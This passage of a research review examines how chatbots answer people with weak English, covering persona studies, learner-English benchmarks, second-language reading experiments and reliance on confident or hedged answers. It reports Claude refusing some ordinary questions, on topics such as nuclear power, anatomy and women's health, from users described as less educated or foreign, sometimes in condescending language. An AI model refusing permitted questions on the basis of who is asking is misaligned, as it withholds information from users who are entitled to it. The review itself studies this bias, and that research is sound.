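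Claude's accuracy dropped partly because it refused some questions, and the accuracy figures count refusals as failures. Across both datasets, Claude refused 3.6% of questions that came without a biography, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 10.9% from less educated foreigners. GPT-4 refused almost none. In some refusals, Claude told the user "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you", although it answered the same question correctly for educated users. Claude also refused some questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and women's health. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to educated users. A refusal deprives the user of information, but the user can see it, so it can't become a missed error.

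The experiment tests how models respond to a particular kind of person more than it tests the effect of language proficiency. The less educated foreigner differs from the control in schooling, nationality and English at once, and the biography may introduce other differences. In an earlier version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) quote a refusal in which Claude mentions "your life experiences in your small village". They also acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they describe, which may exaggerate the results.

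The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The three main tables compare 96 scores with a control, so about five of the differences would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if the biographies had no effect. Chance can't explain a drop of 26 points, but it could explain some of the small differences, such as the one in GPT-4's TruthfulQA score for a less educated American man (78.2%). The results are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because two leading models from the same few months behaved so differently.

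Work on somewhat newer models suggests that a biography is an unusually strong cue. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o-mini, a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, ranging from an explicit statement to an earlier conversation that only hinted at it. More explicit cues produced larger differences between groups, and the choice of cue could change the conclusion about which groups got different answers. They did not test proficiency, but if it works the same way, tests that use a biography stating that the user's English is poor will overstate the effect on users whose level the model has to infer. But they also cite a 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues in which dialect had one of the strongest effects, so how a person writes may be a fairly strong cue too.

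The biography is less artificial for chatbots with memory. ChatGPT, for example, can store personal details from one conversation and use them in the next. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had real users put 13 questions to their own ChatGPT accounts. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, performance was generally worse when the model had personal information, both in this test and with simulated profiles. This suggests that personalisation lowers performance in general, but doesn't show that the effect is larger for users with weak English.

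### Prompts from real writers

The best evidence on real writing comes from *Native Design Bias*, in which Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. Each participant saw a task and its intended answer, and wrote the missing part of the prompt in their own words. The researchers then gave these prompts to five models.

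On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o got 94% right for native writers and 93% for non-native writers, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was slightly larger (95% against 93%) between people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain or the United States and everyone else. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant difference.

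On other tasks the non-native writers did better. In one, participants wrote a food review to match a given star rating, and GPT-4o guessed the rating correctly for 77% of native writers' reviews and 84% of non-native writers'. Its wrong guesses about native writers' reviews tended to be too positive, perhaps because native speakers complain less directly. Non-native writers also scored higher on tasks that asked for longer texts, but that score measured how closely an answer resembled the model's answer to the original prompt. In the paraphrasing task, non-native writers mostly swapped in synonyms and kept the sentence structure, which would raise the score without making the answer better.

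These results probably understate the problem for weaker writers, because most participants rated their English at C1 or C2 and the researchers removed prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task. In actual use, a B1 user's misunderstandings remain unless the user notices and corrects them.

Reusens and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depended on the user's writing or on what the model was told about the user. They instructed the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on non-native writers' prompts fell from 87% to 63% when it was correctly told to treat them as non-native, but stayed at 87% when it was told to treat them as native. Its accuracy on native writers' prompts also fell to 63% when it was told to treat them as non-native. The instruction therefore caused the drop, and these figures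 show no effect from the writing itself.

Some of that drop in accuracy came from the language or format of the replies. Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, apparently only because it had been told that the user was not a native speaker of English. Haiku began to explain its choices, and the automatic marking counted a reply as wrong if it mentioned both options. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93% with either label. Developers who tell a chatbot that its users are non-native speakers to get plainer answers should check how this affects accuracy.

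Users don't normally tell a chatbot whether they are native English speakers, but a model can infer it from their writing. When the researchers asked the GPT models to guess whether a writer was a native speaker, the models cited grammatical errors and awkward phrasing.

### Questions rewritten in learner English

Researchers simulate beginners' English because few beginners would volunteer to write thousands of exam questions in it. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite six benchmarks. The model imitates a writer at CEFR level A with a given first language by replacing difficult words, removing grammar that learners acquire at higher levels, and adding mistakes typical of speakers of that language. A second model checks each change and rejects those that alter the meaning.

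Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used this method on four models, including GPT-5.2. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the original questions correctly. Its score on the rewritten questions ranged from 68.8% (imitating Arabic speakers) to 73.7% (imitating French speakers), so its error rate roughly doubled. Severe typing errors alone lowered the score only to 80.8%. Adding them to the rewritten questions lowered the score by another four or five points in most cases.

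If real beginners lost this much, their writing would matter more than anything they did as readers, unless they caught half of all errors. But the rewriting probably damaged many of the questions more than weak English does. The clearest sign is Lee and colleagues' results on WinoGrande, a test where each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. After rewriting at level A, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6% and GPT-4o-mini from 70.5% to 38.5%. A model that only failed to understand the questions should still have scored about 50%. The answer to a WinoGrande question often depends on a single word, and changing that word can make the other option correct while the answer key stays the same.

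The maths results suggest the same. On the original problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the seven models scored between 91% and 96%. On the level A versions, six of them scored between 75% and 77%, although they differ considerably in ability. This would make sense if the rewriting had made about a fifth of the problems unanswerable for any model. In one of the paper's examples, dropping the small words turns "twice as many cars as" into "twice many car". When Lee and colleagues had people check the second model's decisions, about one in six of the changes it had approved did alter the meaning. In Liu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B lost no more points on MMLU than the much stronger GPT-5.2 did, which also suggests that the drop came from the changed questions.

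Damaged questions aren't entirely unrealistic, however. Someone who can't write "twice as many as" will send the model an unclear problem, and a man who calls his warfarin "blood medicine" leaves out the name needed to identify the interaction with ibuprofen. The model is then answering a different question, and it might answer a native speaker who wrote just as vaguely equally badly. Making the model more robust to weak English wouldn't help much here, but having it ask which medicine he meant would.

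For a B1 writer, the effect may lie between one extra error per hundred answers, as found with real writers who were mostly advanced, and a doubling of errors, as found with simulated beginners. Only prompts from real B1 writers could narrow this wide range.

### Which features of the writing matter

Zhou and colleagues tried to find out which parts of weak English cause the trouble. They took real requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at set levels of fluency. The levels run from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, which come from a scheme for grading learners' essays:

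- content (relevance and development of ideas)
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use (grammar and sentence construction)
- mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like)

The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 variants of writing tasks, such as drafting an email or editing a text. A prompt at the lowest level on every dimension begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", which is clumsy but easy to understand. The researchers gave a sample of 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models.

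The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. A user who asks for help with a letter because his English is poor may therefore get a grammatically clean letter with thin content and plain vocabulary. Because the grammar is clean either way, he has little sign that a better letter was possible.

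This mirroring result is less certain than the rest because it rests on only three models. In the same analysis, prompts with worse grammar and mechanics received answers with *higher* scores, other things being equal. Misspelling a request seems unlikely to improve the reply, so the five fluency scores probably overlap too much for the statistics to separate them. The researchers left organisation out of their analysis of overall quality for this reason.

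That analysis covers all 34 models. A prompt one level higher on a single dimension received an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, with content and mechanics mattering most. A tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points. If the effects of the four remaining dimensions add up, a prompt one level lower on all of them gets an answer that scores 0.26 to 0.46 points worse, a larger drop than from switching to a model a tenth of the size. Going from the top level to the bottom on all four would lower the score by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, about the difference between "good" and "average" on the scale. Few real users are that weak in every respect, and a typical disadvantage is probably a fraction of a point.

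An automatic judge, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the quality of the answers. On 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the average ratings of two people, so they often differed from the human ratings on individual answers. Random differences mostly average out over thousands of answers, but a consistent bias, such as favouring polished style over usefulness, would not.

Another problem is that the judge compared each answer with a clean translation of the original request and did not see the weak prompt. This keeps the judge from marking an answer down because the prompt looks bad, but it also penalises the model for ignoring details it never received. The instructions for the lowest content level asked for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", which changes the request as well as its English. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of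 5 for preserving the meaning, and the ratings had almost no relation to the instructed levels, so the translating model may often have kept the details anyway. Still, part of the effect of content probably comes from asking for less.

These ratings also can't serve as the error rate in the missed-error formula. The judge considered accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, creativity and detail, but the main result is about overall quality in writing tasks. A lively email with the wrong date in it can therefore score higher than a dull one with no false statements.

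Spelling seems to matter most when a request includes instructions about the form of the answer. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added errors to four translation prompts but not to the text being translated. They tested six models on three language pairs. Among the realistic errors, misspellings did the most harm. Simplified phrases like those learners use did little harm, and for one prompt they were associated with better translations.

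The choice among the researchers' four starting prompts mattered more than most realistic errors. A good prompt with a few mistakes could outperform a flawless but poorly chosen one, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. Errors affected short prompts less, partly because short prompts contain fewer words to misspell. An L2 user may therefore benefit more from copying a short prompt that works than from correcting the grammar of a long one.

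The translations usually stayed much the same, even when the instruction was almost illegible, but models followed the instruction less closely. They added explanations, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a benchmark of checkable instructions, where severe typos lowered GPT-5.2's score from 78% to 53% and learner English lowered it to 64%.

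If a chatbot adds an explanation to a translation, a reader who knows the target language can delete it in seconds. A patient with little English who has a chatbot translate her symptoms for a doctor can't tell where the translation ends, so she may hand over the explanation too.

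## Reading experiments: noticing false statements and hedges in a second language

Whether the man in Leeds notices the false sentence about ibuprofen in his chatbot's answer depends partly on how people read in a second language. Psychologists and applied linguists were studying this long before chatbots existed. Their experiments used trivia questions, sentences about plane crashes and statements from farming research, and none involved AI. They tested two abilities he needs, which are noticing that a statement is false and noticing how sure its writer is.

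### Two opposed predictions

Most people find reading harder in a second language than in their first. In *The Bilingual Moses Illusion*, Bautista Martín (2022) explains that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. On the cognitive load account, second-language readers miss more errors because working out what the words mean leaves less attention for asking whether they are true. On the controlled processing account, they miss fewer because the extra effort makes them read more slowly and carefully.

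Some evidence suggests that difficulty in reading can help people notice errors. In 2008, Song and Schwarz found that readers caught more false details when the text was in a font that was hard to read. But other researchers who repeated the experiment in 2022 did not find this benefit.

The controlled processing account relies mainly on the "foreign language effect", the finding that people judge and decide differently in a foreign language. Purpuri, Vasta and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Beyond the foreign language effect*. In various experiments, people using a foreign language were less averse to risk, less superstitious and more willing to accept some harm for a better overall outcome. The usual explanation is that a foreign language provokes weaker emotions, so people can think more analytically.

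The foreign language effect doesn't appear in every task. One series of six studies found that using a foreign language made no difference to two common errors of judgement, and Bautista Martín cites evidence that it makes logical reasoning worse. Some of the researchers who established the effect have suggested that it may occur only with emotional material. The sentence "Ibuprofen is also safe" is not very emotional, so the effect might not help the man even if it is real.

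### The Moses illusion

Psychologists have tested the two predictions with a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. This mistake is called the Moses illusion. It is the best-known semantic illusion, in which a reader accepts a wrong word because it fits the context.

*The how and the when of semantic illusions* (Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiments, which the psychologists Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. They began by having people read the questions aloud. These readers still fell for the illusion, so they had not simply skipped the name. Rewording the question as a statement ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") reduced the illusion but did not remove it. The choice of name mattered most. Adam and Abraham worked about as well as Moses,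 but people easily spotted names from outside the Bible, such as Nixon.

A common explanation is that readers check whether a sentence roughly matches something in memory and move on if it does, rather than comparing every word with what they know. A sentence that mentions a biblical figure, a flood and pairs of animals matches the story of Noah well enough. This saves a lot of time and usually does no harm, because most sentences people read aren't written to trick them.

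A fluent chatbot answer with one wrong detail resembles the Moses question. A language model produces likely continuations, so when it gets a name wrong, the wrong name tends to fit the context. Ibuprofen, like paracetamol, is a common painkiller, so it seems plausible in an answer about back pain even when it is the wrong drug. The man would probably have noticed the error if the chatbot had named something unrelated to pain relief, such as toothpaste.

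Researchers who study the illusion usually check that participants know the right answer and discard the trials where they don't, so that they can separate failing to notice an error from not knowing the subject. Many chatbot users, by contrast, ask because they don't know the answer, so the detection rates in these experiments are probably too high for them. Even people who know the subject can miss errors. Bautista Martín cites a study in which experts also fell for illusions in their own field, and another in which paying people to do well made no significant difference.

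### The illusion in two languages

The clearest evidence for the cognitive load account comes from a Belgian study, *Moses or Noah?* (Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues, 2021), which tested Dutch speakers who had learned English later in life and knew it well. They read questions in both languages on a screen and answered them aloud while a device tracked their eyes. Overall, they missed the wrong word in more than half of the trials, and more often in English than in Dutch.

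They also read more slowly in English. But on the questions with a wrong word, they looked at words, skipped them and went back to them about as often in both languages. They apparently spent the extra time understanding the English rather than checking it.

A smaller study of Italians who had learned German found a difference in the same direction. Geipel and colleagues (2015) gave each participant the task in only one language. According to Bautista Martín, about 35% noticed the errors in Italian and about 16% in German, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Geipel and colleagues concluded that the language made no difference, though a drop of more than half would matter if it were real.

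Vaessen (2017), in *The effect of semantic illusions on L1 and L2 sentence processing*, tested Dutch speakers of English in two experiments. In one, as Fernandes and colleagues describe it, participants heard questions and judged whether they were correct, and they fell for significantly more illusions in English than in Dutch. In the other, they read the questions one word at a time, without being able to look back, and the difference disappeared. Their level of English did not affect the results of either experiment.

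Fernandes and colleagues tested 40 people whose first language was Portuguese and who also spoke German. Twenty-one were early bilinguals, who had started German by about age ten, most of them much earlier. The other 19 were late bilinguals, who had started at 13 or older. Participants read sentences in short segments and then said whether each sentence made sense. One false sentence described a plane crash after which the authorities "buried the survivors". The researchers also tested native speakers of each language who did not know the other.

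| | False sentences missed, German | False sentences missed, Portuguese | Correct sentences rejected, German | Correct sentences rejected, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early bilinguals | 32.0% | 42.5% | 28.9% | 21.6% |
| Late bilinguals | 43.1% | 53.5% | 26.2% | 26.3% |
| Native speakers (separate groups) | 33.0% | 28.9% | 17.6% | 24.1% |

Both bilingual groups missed fewer errors in German, their second language. For the early bilinguals, this could partly be because they were more inclined to reject any German sentence, since they also rejected more correct ones in German. The late bilinguals rejected correct sentences equally often in both languages, so they were better at telling true from false in German.

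Both groups did about ten percentage points better in German. The late bilinguals' result fits the controlled processing account, but the early bilinguals' result counts against it. If effort made readers careful, only the late group should have done better in German, because German was harder only for them. On a 75-item vocabulary test, the late bilinguals scored 56 in German and 66 in Portuguese, while the early bilinguals scored 67 in German and 65 in Portuguese.

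Differences between the sentences in the two languages don't explain the gap well either, because the native speakers of Portuguese missed slightly fewer errors than the native speakers of German. They also missed far fewer than the late bilinguals (29% compared with 54%), although both groups had grown up with Portuguese and read the same Portuguese sentences. The native speakers averaged about 21 years old, and many were students, while the bilinguals averaged about 37. Differences between the participants may therefore have mattered more than the language they read.

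The study was also small, and the researchers estimated that their analyses of errors had between a 20% and a 78% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. They conclude that illusions occur equally in both languages, although their test found a significantly larger effect in Portuguese (p = 0.006). Bautista Martín cites a 2022 report by Fernandes and colleagues, also on Portuguese speakers of German, that found more illusions in German. These results are too inconsistent to support much confidence in either direction.

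Bautista Martín's study tested 41 people who had learned both Spanish and Catalan before the age of seven. They rated their proficiency at 0.97 out of 1 in Spanish and 0.92 in Catalan. Each read 37 test sentences in each language, about half of them false. They accepted about 17% of the false sentences in Spanish, and the rate in Catalan was not significantly different. Thirty-three native Spanish speakers who knew no Catalan accepted about 15%.

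The two studies counted differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Belgian ones, though they look much better. Bautista Martín's participants could also answer "I don't know". The native Spanish speakers rejected 69% of false sentences, accepted 15% and said they didn't know for the remaining 16%. Their detection rate was therefore 69%, rather than the 85% that results from counting "I don't know" as a detection.

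Some illusions may also have gone uncounted because the check on participants' knowledge came after the reading task. It asked, for example, which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Someone might answer "Moses" because they had just read it, and the researcher would then discard the trial as a gap in knowledge. In the bilingual experiment, about 15% of trials were excluded for wrong answers to these questions.

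When participants accepted a false sentence, they generally read it about as fast as a correct one. However, Fernandes and colleagues found that bilingual readers slowed down by roughly a tenth of a second just after the wrong word, even in sentences they went on to accept. These readers may have sensed a problem, but not strongly enough to object. Users who rely on a gut feeling to decide when to check an answer may therefore get little warning.

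### Does proficiency explain the pattern?

Proficiency did not consistently predict how well readers caught errors in these studies. The Spanish-Catalan bilinguals, who rated themselves highly in both languages, did about equally well in both, and some groups with a weaker second language missed more errors in it. But the early Portuguese-German bilinguals also knew their two languages about equally well, and they missed more errors in Portuguese. Within individual studies, Vaessen found no effect of English proficiency, and Fernandes and colleagues found no effect of how much stronger one language was than the other.

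How the sentences were presented fits the results about as well. Participants did worse in a second language when they heard the questions or read them freely, but not in the three experiments that presented the text piece by piece and didn't let them look back. Reading piece by piece may force everyone to attend to each word, which removes fluent readers' usual advantage. People can read chatbot answers freely, so the experiments with free reading are probably a better guide, and Dhaene and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant of them.

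In the Italian-German study, 16% of readers noticed an error in their second language and 35% in their first, so 84% and 65% missed it. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that made errors equally often in both languages, users would miss roughly 1.3 times as many errors in their second language. With the figures from Fernandes and colleagues, they would miss about 0.8 times as many. Even the larger effect is small compared with the sixfold gap between Icelandic and English in the error rates of Thoresen and Smart's largest model.

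These estimates apply to people who read their second language well. The experiments provide little evidence about readers at A2 or B1, who may not know key words in a sentence. Someone who doesn't know the word "survivors" can't notice that burying them is absurd. Detection very likely gets worse at those levels, but how much worse is unknown.

Purpuri and colleagues show how low proficiency affects understanding and how easily researchers can blame it for something else. They randomly assigned 304 Italian speakers to answer a questionnaire in Italian or English. Participants rated how literally true sentences such as "Planets know things" were, from 1 (metaphorical) to 5 (literal). People who take such sentences literally tend to hold more supernatural beliefs. Participants also read short stories and rated how strongly two events in each were connected. In one story, a marketing professional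 skips a ritual before a meeting and then has an idea rejected.

Those answering in English were no less inclined to superstition, which is evidence against the idea that a foreign language makes people more analytical. The language made no difference to the ratings of the stories, and the English group took the odd sentences slightly more literally, with an average of 2.56 compared with 2.37.

The researchers then compared 110 participants who rated their English at B1 or B2 with 98 who rated it at C1 or C2. The questionnaire also contained plain metaphors, such as "Howling wind is a flute". Both groups recognised these as metaphors in Italian, and the stronger group also did so in English. The weaker group rated them as clearly more literal in English. They probably had trouble understanding the English sentences, because participants with similar English had no trouble with the metaphors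 in Italian.

The pattern was different for the stories. People with weaker English saw more of a connection between unrelated events even when they read the stories in Italian. Poor English can't have made the Italian harder to understand, so Purpuri and colleagues suspect the cause is something that tends to go with proficiency, such as general knowledge, education or reasoning ability. The result is weak, since proficiency explained about 2% of the variation (p = 0.044) in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

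The design is still a useful safeguard in chatbot studies. If B1 readers miss more errors than C1 readers in an English answer, their weaker English may not be the reason. Researchers should also test both groups in their first language. Only the part of the gap that disappears in the first-language test can be due to English proficiency.

### Noticing how sure the writer is

A hedge can help a reader who doesn't know whether a claim is true, but only if the reader notices it and understands roughly how much doubt it expresses.

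Low (1996), in *Intensifiers and hedges in questionnaire items and the lexical invisibility hypothesis*, suggested that people who fill in questionnaires usually overlook hedges and extreme intensifiers, such as "extremely". For example, they might give the same answer to "I am somewhat worried about exams" and "I am extremely worried about exams", because they react to the worry and ignore the adverb. Low tested this hypothesis by having undergraduates in York think aloud as they answered. These students were native English speakers, so a reader who overlooks a hedge doesn't necessarily have a language problem.

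*Learners' Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse* (Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović, 2026) describes a 2005 study in which academics had to find the expressions they had used to tone down claims in their own papers. They missed many that linguists would count as hedges. PhD students who read the same texts agreed with the linguists more often than the writers did.

In 2000, the linguist Ken Hyland tested Low's hypothesis on second-language readers, students who spoke Cantonese natively and had fairly good English. They read a passage about language learning that was full of hedges and boosters, then marked the writer as "completely certain", "fairly sure" or "uncertain" about each of 15 statements. In the think-aloud part, 14 of them explained afterwards which words had guided them. They noticed boosters more than hedges and often based their judgement on words about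 the topic, which led them to misjudge the writer's certainty.

Such explanations are imperfect evidence of what people notice, since a student may take in a "perhaps" without mentioning it later. The questionnaire has the opposite problem, because people who are asked how certain a writer is will start looking for signs of certainty, and ordinary readers of a chatbot answer are not asked.

### Proficiency and the strength of a hedge

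Đorđević and colleagues used a similar questionnaire with 91 agriculture students in Belgrade, mostly at A2 or B1. The researchers wrote 15 English sentences modelled on articles from two journals about crops, with familiar technical vocabulary. Four expressed certainty ("clearly", "demonstrate"), six probability and five possibility. The hedges included "probably", "it seems that" and "may affect". The students judged how certain the writer was, then named the words that had helped them decide.

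They judged 73% of the certainty sentences correctly, 53% of the probability sentences and 31% of the possibility sentences. The wrong answers are at least as interesting as the right ones. The paper lists the answers to each sentence, and averaging them by type gives these shares:

| What the sentence expressed | Students chose "completely certain" | "Fairly sure" | "Uncertain" | "I don't know" |
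|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | **73%** | 12% | 12% | 3% |
| Probability | 14% | **53%** | 27% | 5% |
| Possibility | 27% | 37% | **31%** | 5% |

The figures in bold are the correct answers. Hedges expressing probability were not invisible to the students, who took these sentences for statements of fact only 14% of the time. They were about twice as likely to read too much doubt into the sentence as to see none. They had more trouble judging how much doubt a hedge expresses, and "fairly sure" was their most common answer for both probability and possibility.

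For one of the possibility sentences, for example, more than 70% of the students correctly named the word or phrase that showed how committed the writer was. Yet none of the 42 master's students and only about 10% of the 49 bachelor's students judged the writer to be uncertain, and most chose "fairly sure". Most had noticed the hedge but thought it expressed more certainty than the researchers did.

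The researchers' answers are open to dispute. A scientist who writes that a pesticide "may affect" bees could be fairly sure that it does and be hedging only out of academic custom. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so some of the errors may reflect disagreement about English usage rather than weak English.

Other students did overlook hedges. When asked which words had guided them, some named "pests", "compost" or "pesticides", much as Hyland's students had relied on words about the topic. The hedge "potential" was the hardest to spot. Only 7% of the master's students and 27% of the bachelor's students picked it out, and more than half of each group thought the sentence expressed certainty.

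Proficiency mattered, but less than the paper's conclusions suggest. Its correlation with correct judgements of certainty was 0.30, so proficiency accounted for about 9% of the differences between students in those judgements. Its correlation with naming the right words was 0.39. Only 15 of the students were above B1, so both results are weak evidence about advanced readers.

Teaching seems to have helped little. The master's students, who had learned about hedges and boosters in class and practised finding them in research articles, judged 7.7 of the 15 sentences correctly on average. The bachelor's students, who had not been taught this, judged 7.6 correctly. The bachelor's students had somewhat better English, but the two groups also did about equally well when students at similar levels were compared. A short guide to words like "possibly" in chatbot answers may therefore help users less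 than its writers hope.

Đorđević and colleagues suggest that Serbian culture may play a part, because academics who write in Serbian hedge less than those who write in English. This is plausible, but a study from Japan that they also cite makes it less convincing. Students there recognised expressions of certainty but struggled with "could", "possible" and "probable", even though linguists cited by Rathi and colleagues say that Japanese speakers hedge routinely. Hedging routinely in a first language doesn't seem to be enough to make English hedges clear.

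### From academic prose to a chatbot's "probably"

It is uncertain how well these results apply to chatbots. A chatbot's "probably" or "I'm not sure" is easier to understand than an academic's "it has been assumed that", so users may do better than the Serbian students. But the students read short, isolated sentences, had 45 minutes, and knew they were supposed to judge certainty, so a user who skims four paragraphs for the name of a painkiller is likely to notice less.

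The samples are also small and consist of university students, who read more than most people, and nearly all of the research concerns English as the second language. The shares in the table may be quite different for warehouse workers or for people reading German as a foreign language. The finding that readers recognise boosters more reliably than hedges is firmer because it appeared among Cantonese, Japanese and Serbian speakers.

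For a chatbot, this would mean that readers understand its confidence better than its doubt. Suppose a developer has a model write "probably" when it is 75% sure and "possibly" when it is 40% sure. Readers like the Serbian students would miss much of that distinction, since they most often read both kinds of hedge as "fairly sure". Even if the model chose between the two words accurately, a B1 reader who treats them as the same would benefit little.

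A blunter warning, with the doubt in simple words and an instruction for the reader, might work better. An example is "I am not sure about this, so ask a pharmacist before you take it". None of these experiments tested such a warning. They also didn't measure the most important outcome, whether readers who notice the doubt still rely on the answer.

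## Reliance experiments: bilingual people and confident chatbot answers

A reader can notice a hedge and still follow the advice. To measure how often this happens, researchers show people AI answers worded with more or less confidence and record whether they accept each one. Most of these experiments used only English. Rathi and colleagues tested the same bilingual people in two languages, so their study is the most direct evidence on whether the language of an answer changes how much people rely on it.

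### The English experiments

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, set up the task that Rathi and colleagues later reused. They showed 25 people in the United States obscure questions, such as what the capital of Palau is, with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer ("I'm certain it's..." or "Perhaps it's..."). Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They were unlikely to know the answer and couldn't see the agent's, so they had to go by the wording. Nearly 90% relied on the agent when the wording was confident, and nearly 90% also did so when it was a plain statement like "The answer is...". When the wording was hedged, about 90% chose to look the answer up.

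Plain statements matter most in practice, because the nine models in the study hedged or boosted only about 5% of their answers unless the prompt encouraged it. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites newer work in which models still hedged little. Human raters are probably part of the cause, because developers train chatbots with reward models, programs that imitate the raters' scores. One reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so a chatbot trained with it would learn to avoid hedges.

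Hedges have a weaker effect when people can see the whole answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw full answers with links from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could search the internet. When the engine was wrong and never hedged, participants answered correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

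For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". This raised the share of all questions that participants answered correctly from 64% to 73%. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. Even the first-person hedge prevented only a few of the errors, since participants in that group accepted about 48% of the wrong answers with a hedge, compared with 56% of those without one.

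In real conversations, hedges also seem to prompt some checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 English exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim. Hedged answers were associated with requests for evidence and, slightly less strongly, with disputes. Such records can't show whether the hedges caused the checking, or whether users looked something up elsewhere.

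### How sure the models sounded in five languages

In the first half of their study, Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin versions. The Japanese version was a machine translation that people had checked by hand.

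Chatbots rarely hedge unless prompted to, so each prompt contained ten worked examples whose answers expressed a degree of certainty. Five answers were hedged ("I think it might be A") and five were boosted ("I have no doubt that it is C"). Three annotators per language then rated from 1 to 7 how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. Phrases rated 1 or 2 counted as hedges, those rated 6 or 7 as boosters, and the rest as moderate.

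GPT-4o broadly followed the customs that linguists describe. It hedged 59% of its answers in Japanese, but only about 9% in French and 4% in English. It used boosters, which are words that express certainty, in 42% of its answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
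| All answers that were wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Answers that included a phrase of certainty | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |

GPT-4o's boosters were somewhat informative, since boosted answers were wrong less often than answers in general. In English, the error rate was about 40% lower among boosted answers than among all answers, compared with about 25% lower in Mandarin. The figure for Mandarin is therefore higher both because GPT-4o made more errors in Mandarin and because it used boosters so freely that they distinguished less between right and wrong answers.

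The last row of the table shows a serious weakness. The researchers dropped every answer without a phrase of certainty, so the 11% for English describes fewer than a third of GPT-4o's English answers, while the 16% for French describes most of its French ones. This could make GPT-4o's English boosters look less reliable than they are if it tended to omit the phrase on easy questions, or more reliable if it tended to omit it on hard ones. Users would also see the dropped answers as plain statements, which people tend to trust at least as much as boosted ones.

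The prompts may also have made the phrases less informative. The researchers chose the example questions at random and put the hedged and boosted examples in random order, so the model could learn from them to add a phrase but not when to hedge or boost. In one example, the correct answer to a maths question comes with "I don't know if it's C". A model that copied this pattern closely would hedge and boost regardless of how likely its answer was to be correct.

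The Llama models did much worse, and their boosters were hardly a sign of accuracy. In English, 36% of the larger model's boosted answers were wrong, compared with 33% of all its answers. In German, 66% of the larger model's boosted answers were wrong, as were 77% of the smaller model's. But the smaller model got only 23% of all the German questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though Llama 3.1 officially supports German. The German test was probably flawed, perhaps in its translation or answer format, so these figures are weak evidence of how Llama performs for German speakers.

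### How much bilingual people relied on the answers

For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, with the languages in random order. As in the earlier task, participants saw only the opening words of each answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. In each language, five openings were boosted, five hedged, five plain and 15 moderate.

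The paper combines the two halves into one number:

overreliance risk = share of boosted answers that people rely on × share of boosted answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this gives:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on boosted answers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Boosted answers that are wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

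If GPT-4o gives 100 boosted answers in Japanese, about 15 are wrong, and people rely on about 12 of those. In English, about 11 are wrong, and people rely on seven or eight. The risk of relying on a wrong boosted answer is therefore about 1.6 times as high in Japanese. The higher error rate among boosted answers in Japanese accounts for a factor of 1.3, and readers' greater reliance on them accounts for a factor of 1.2.

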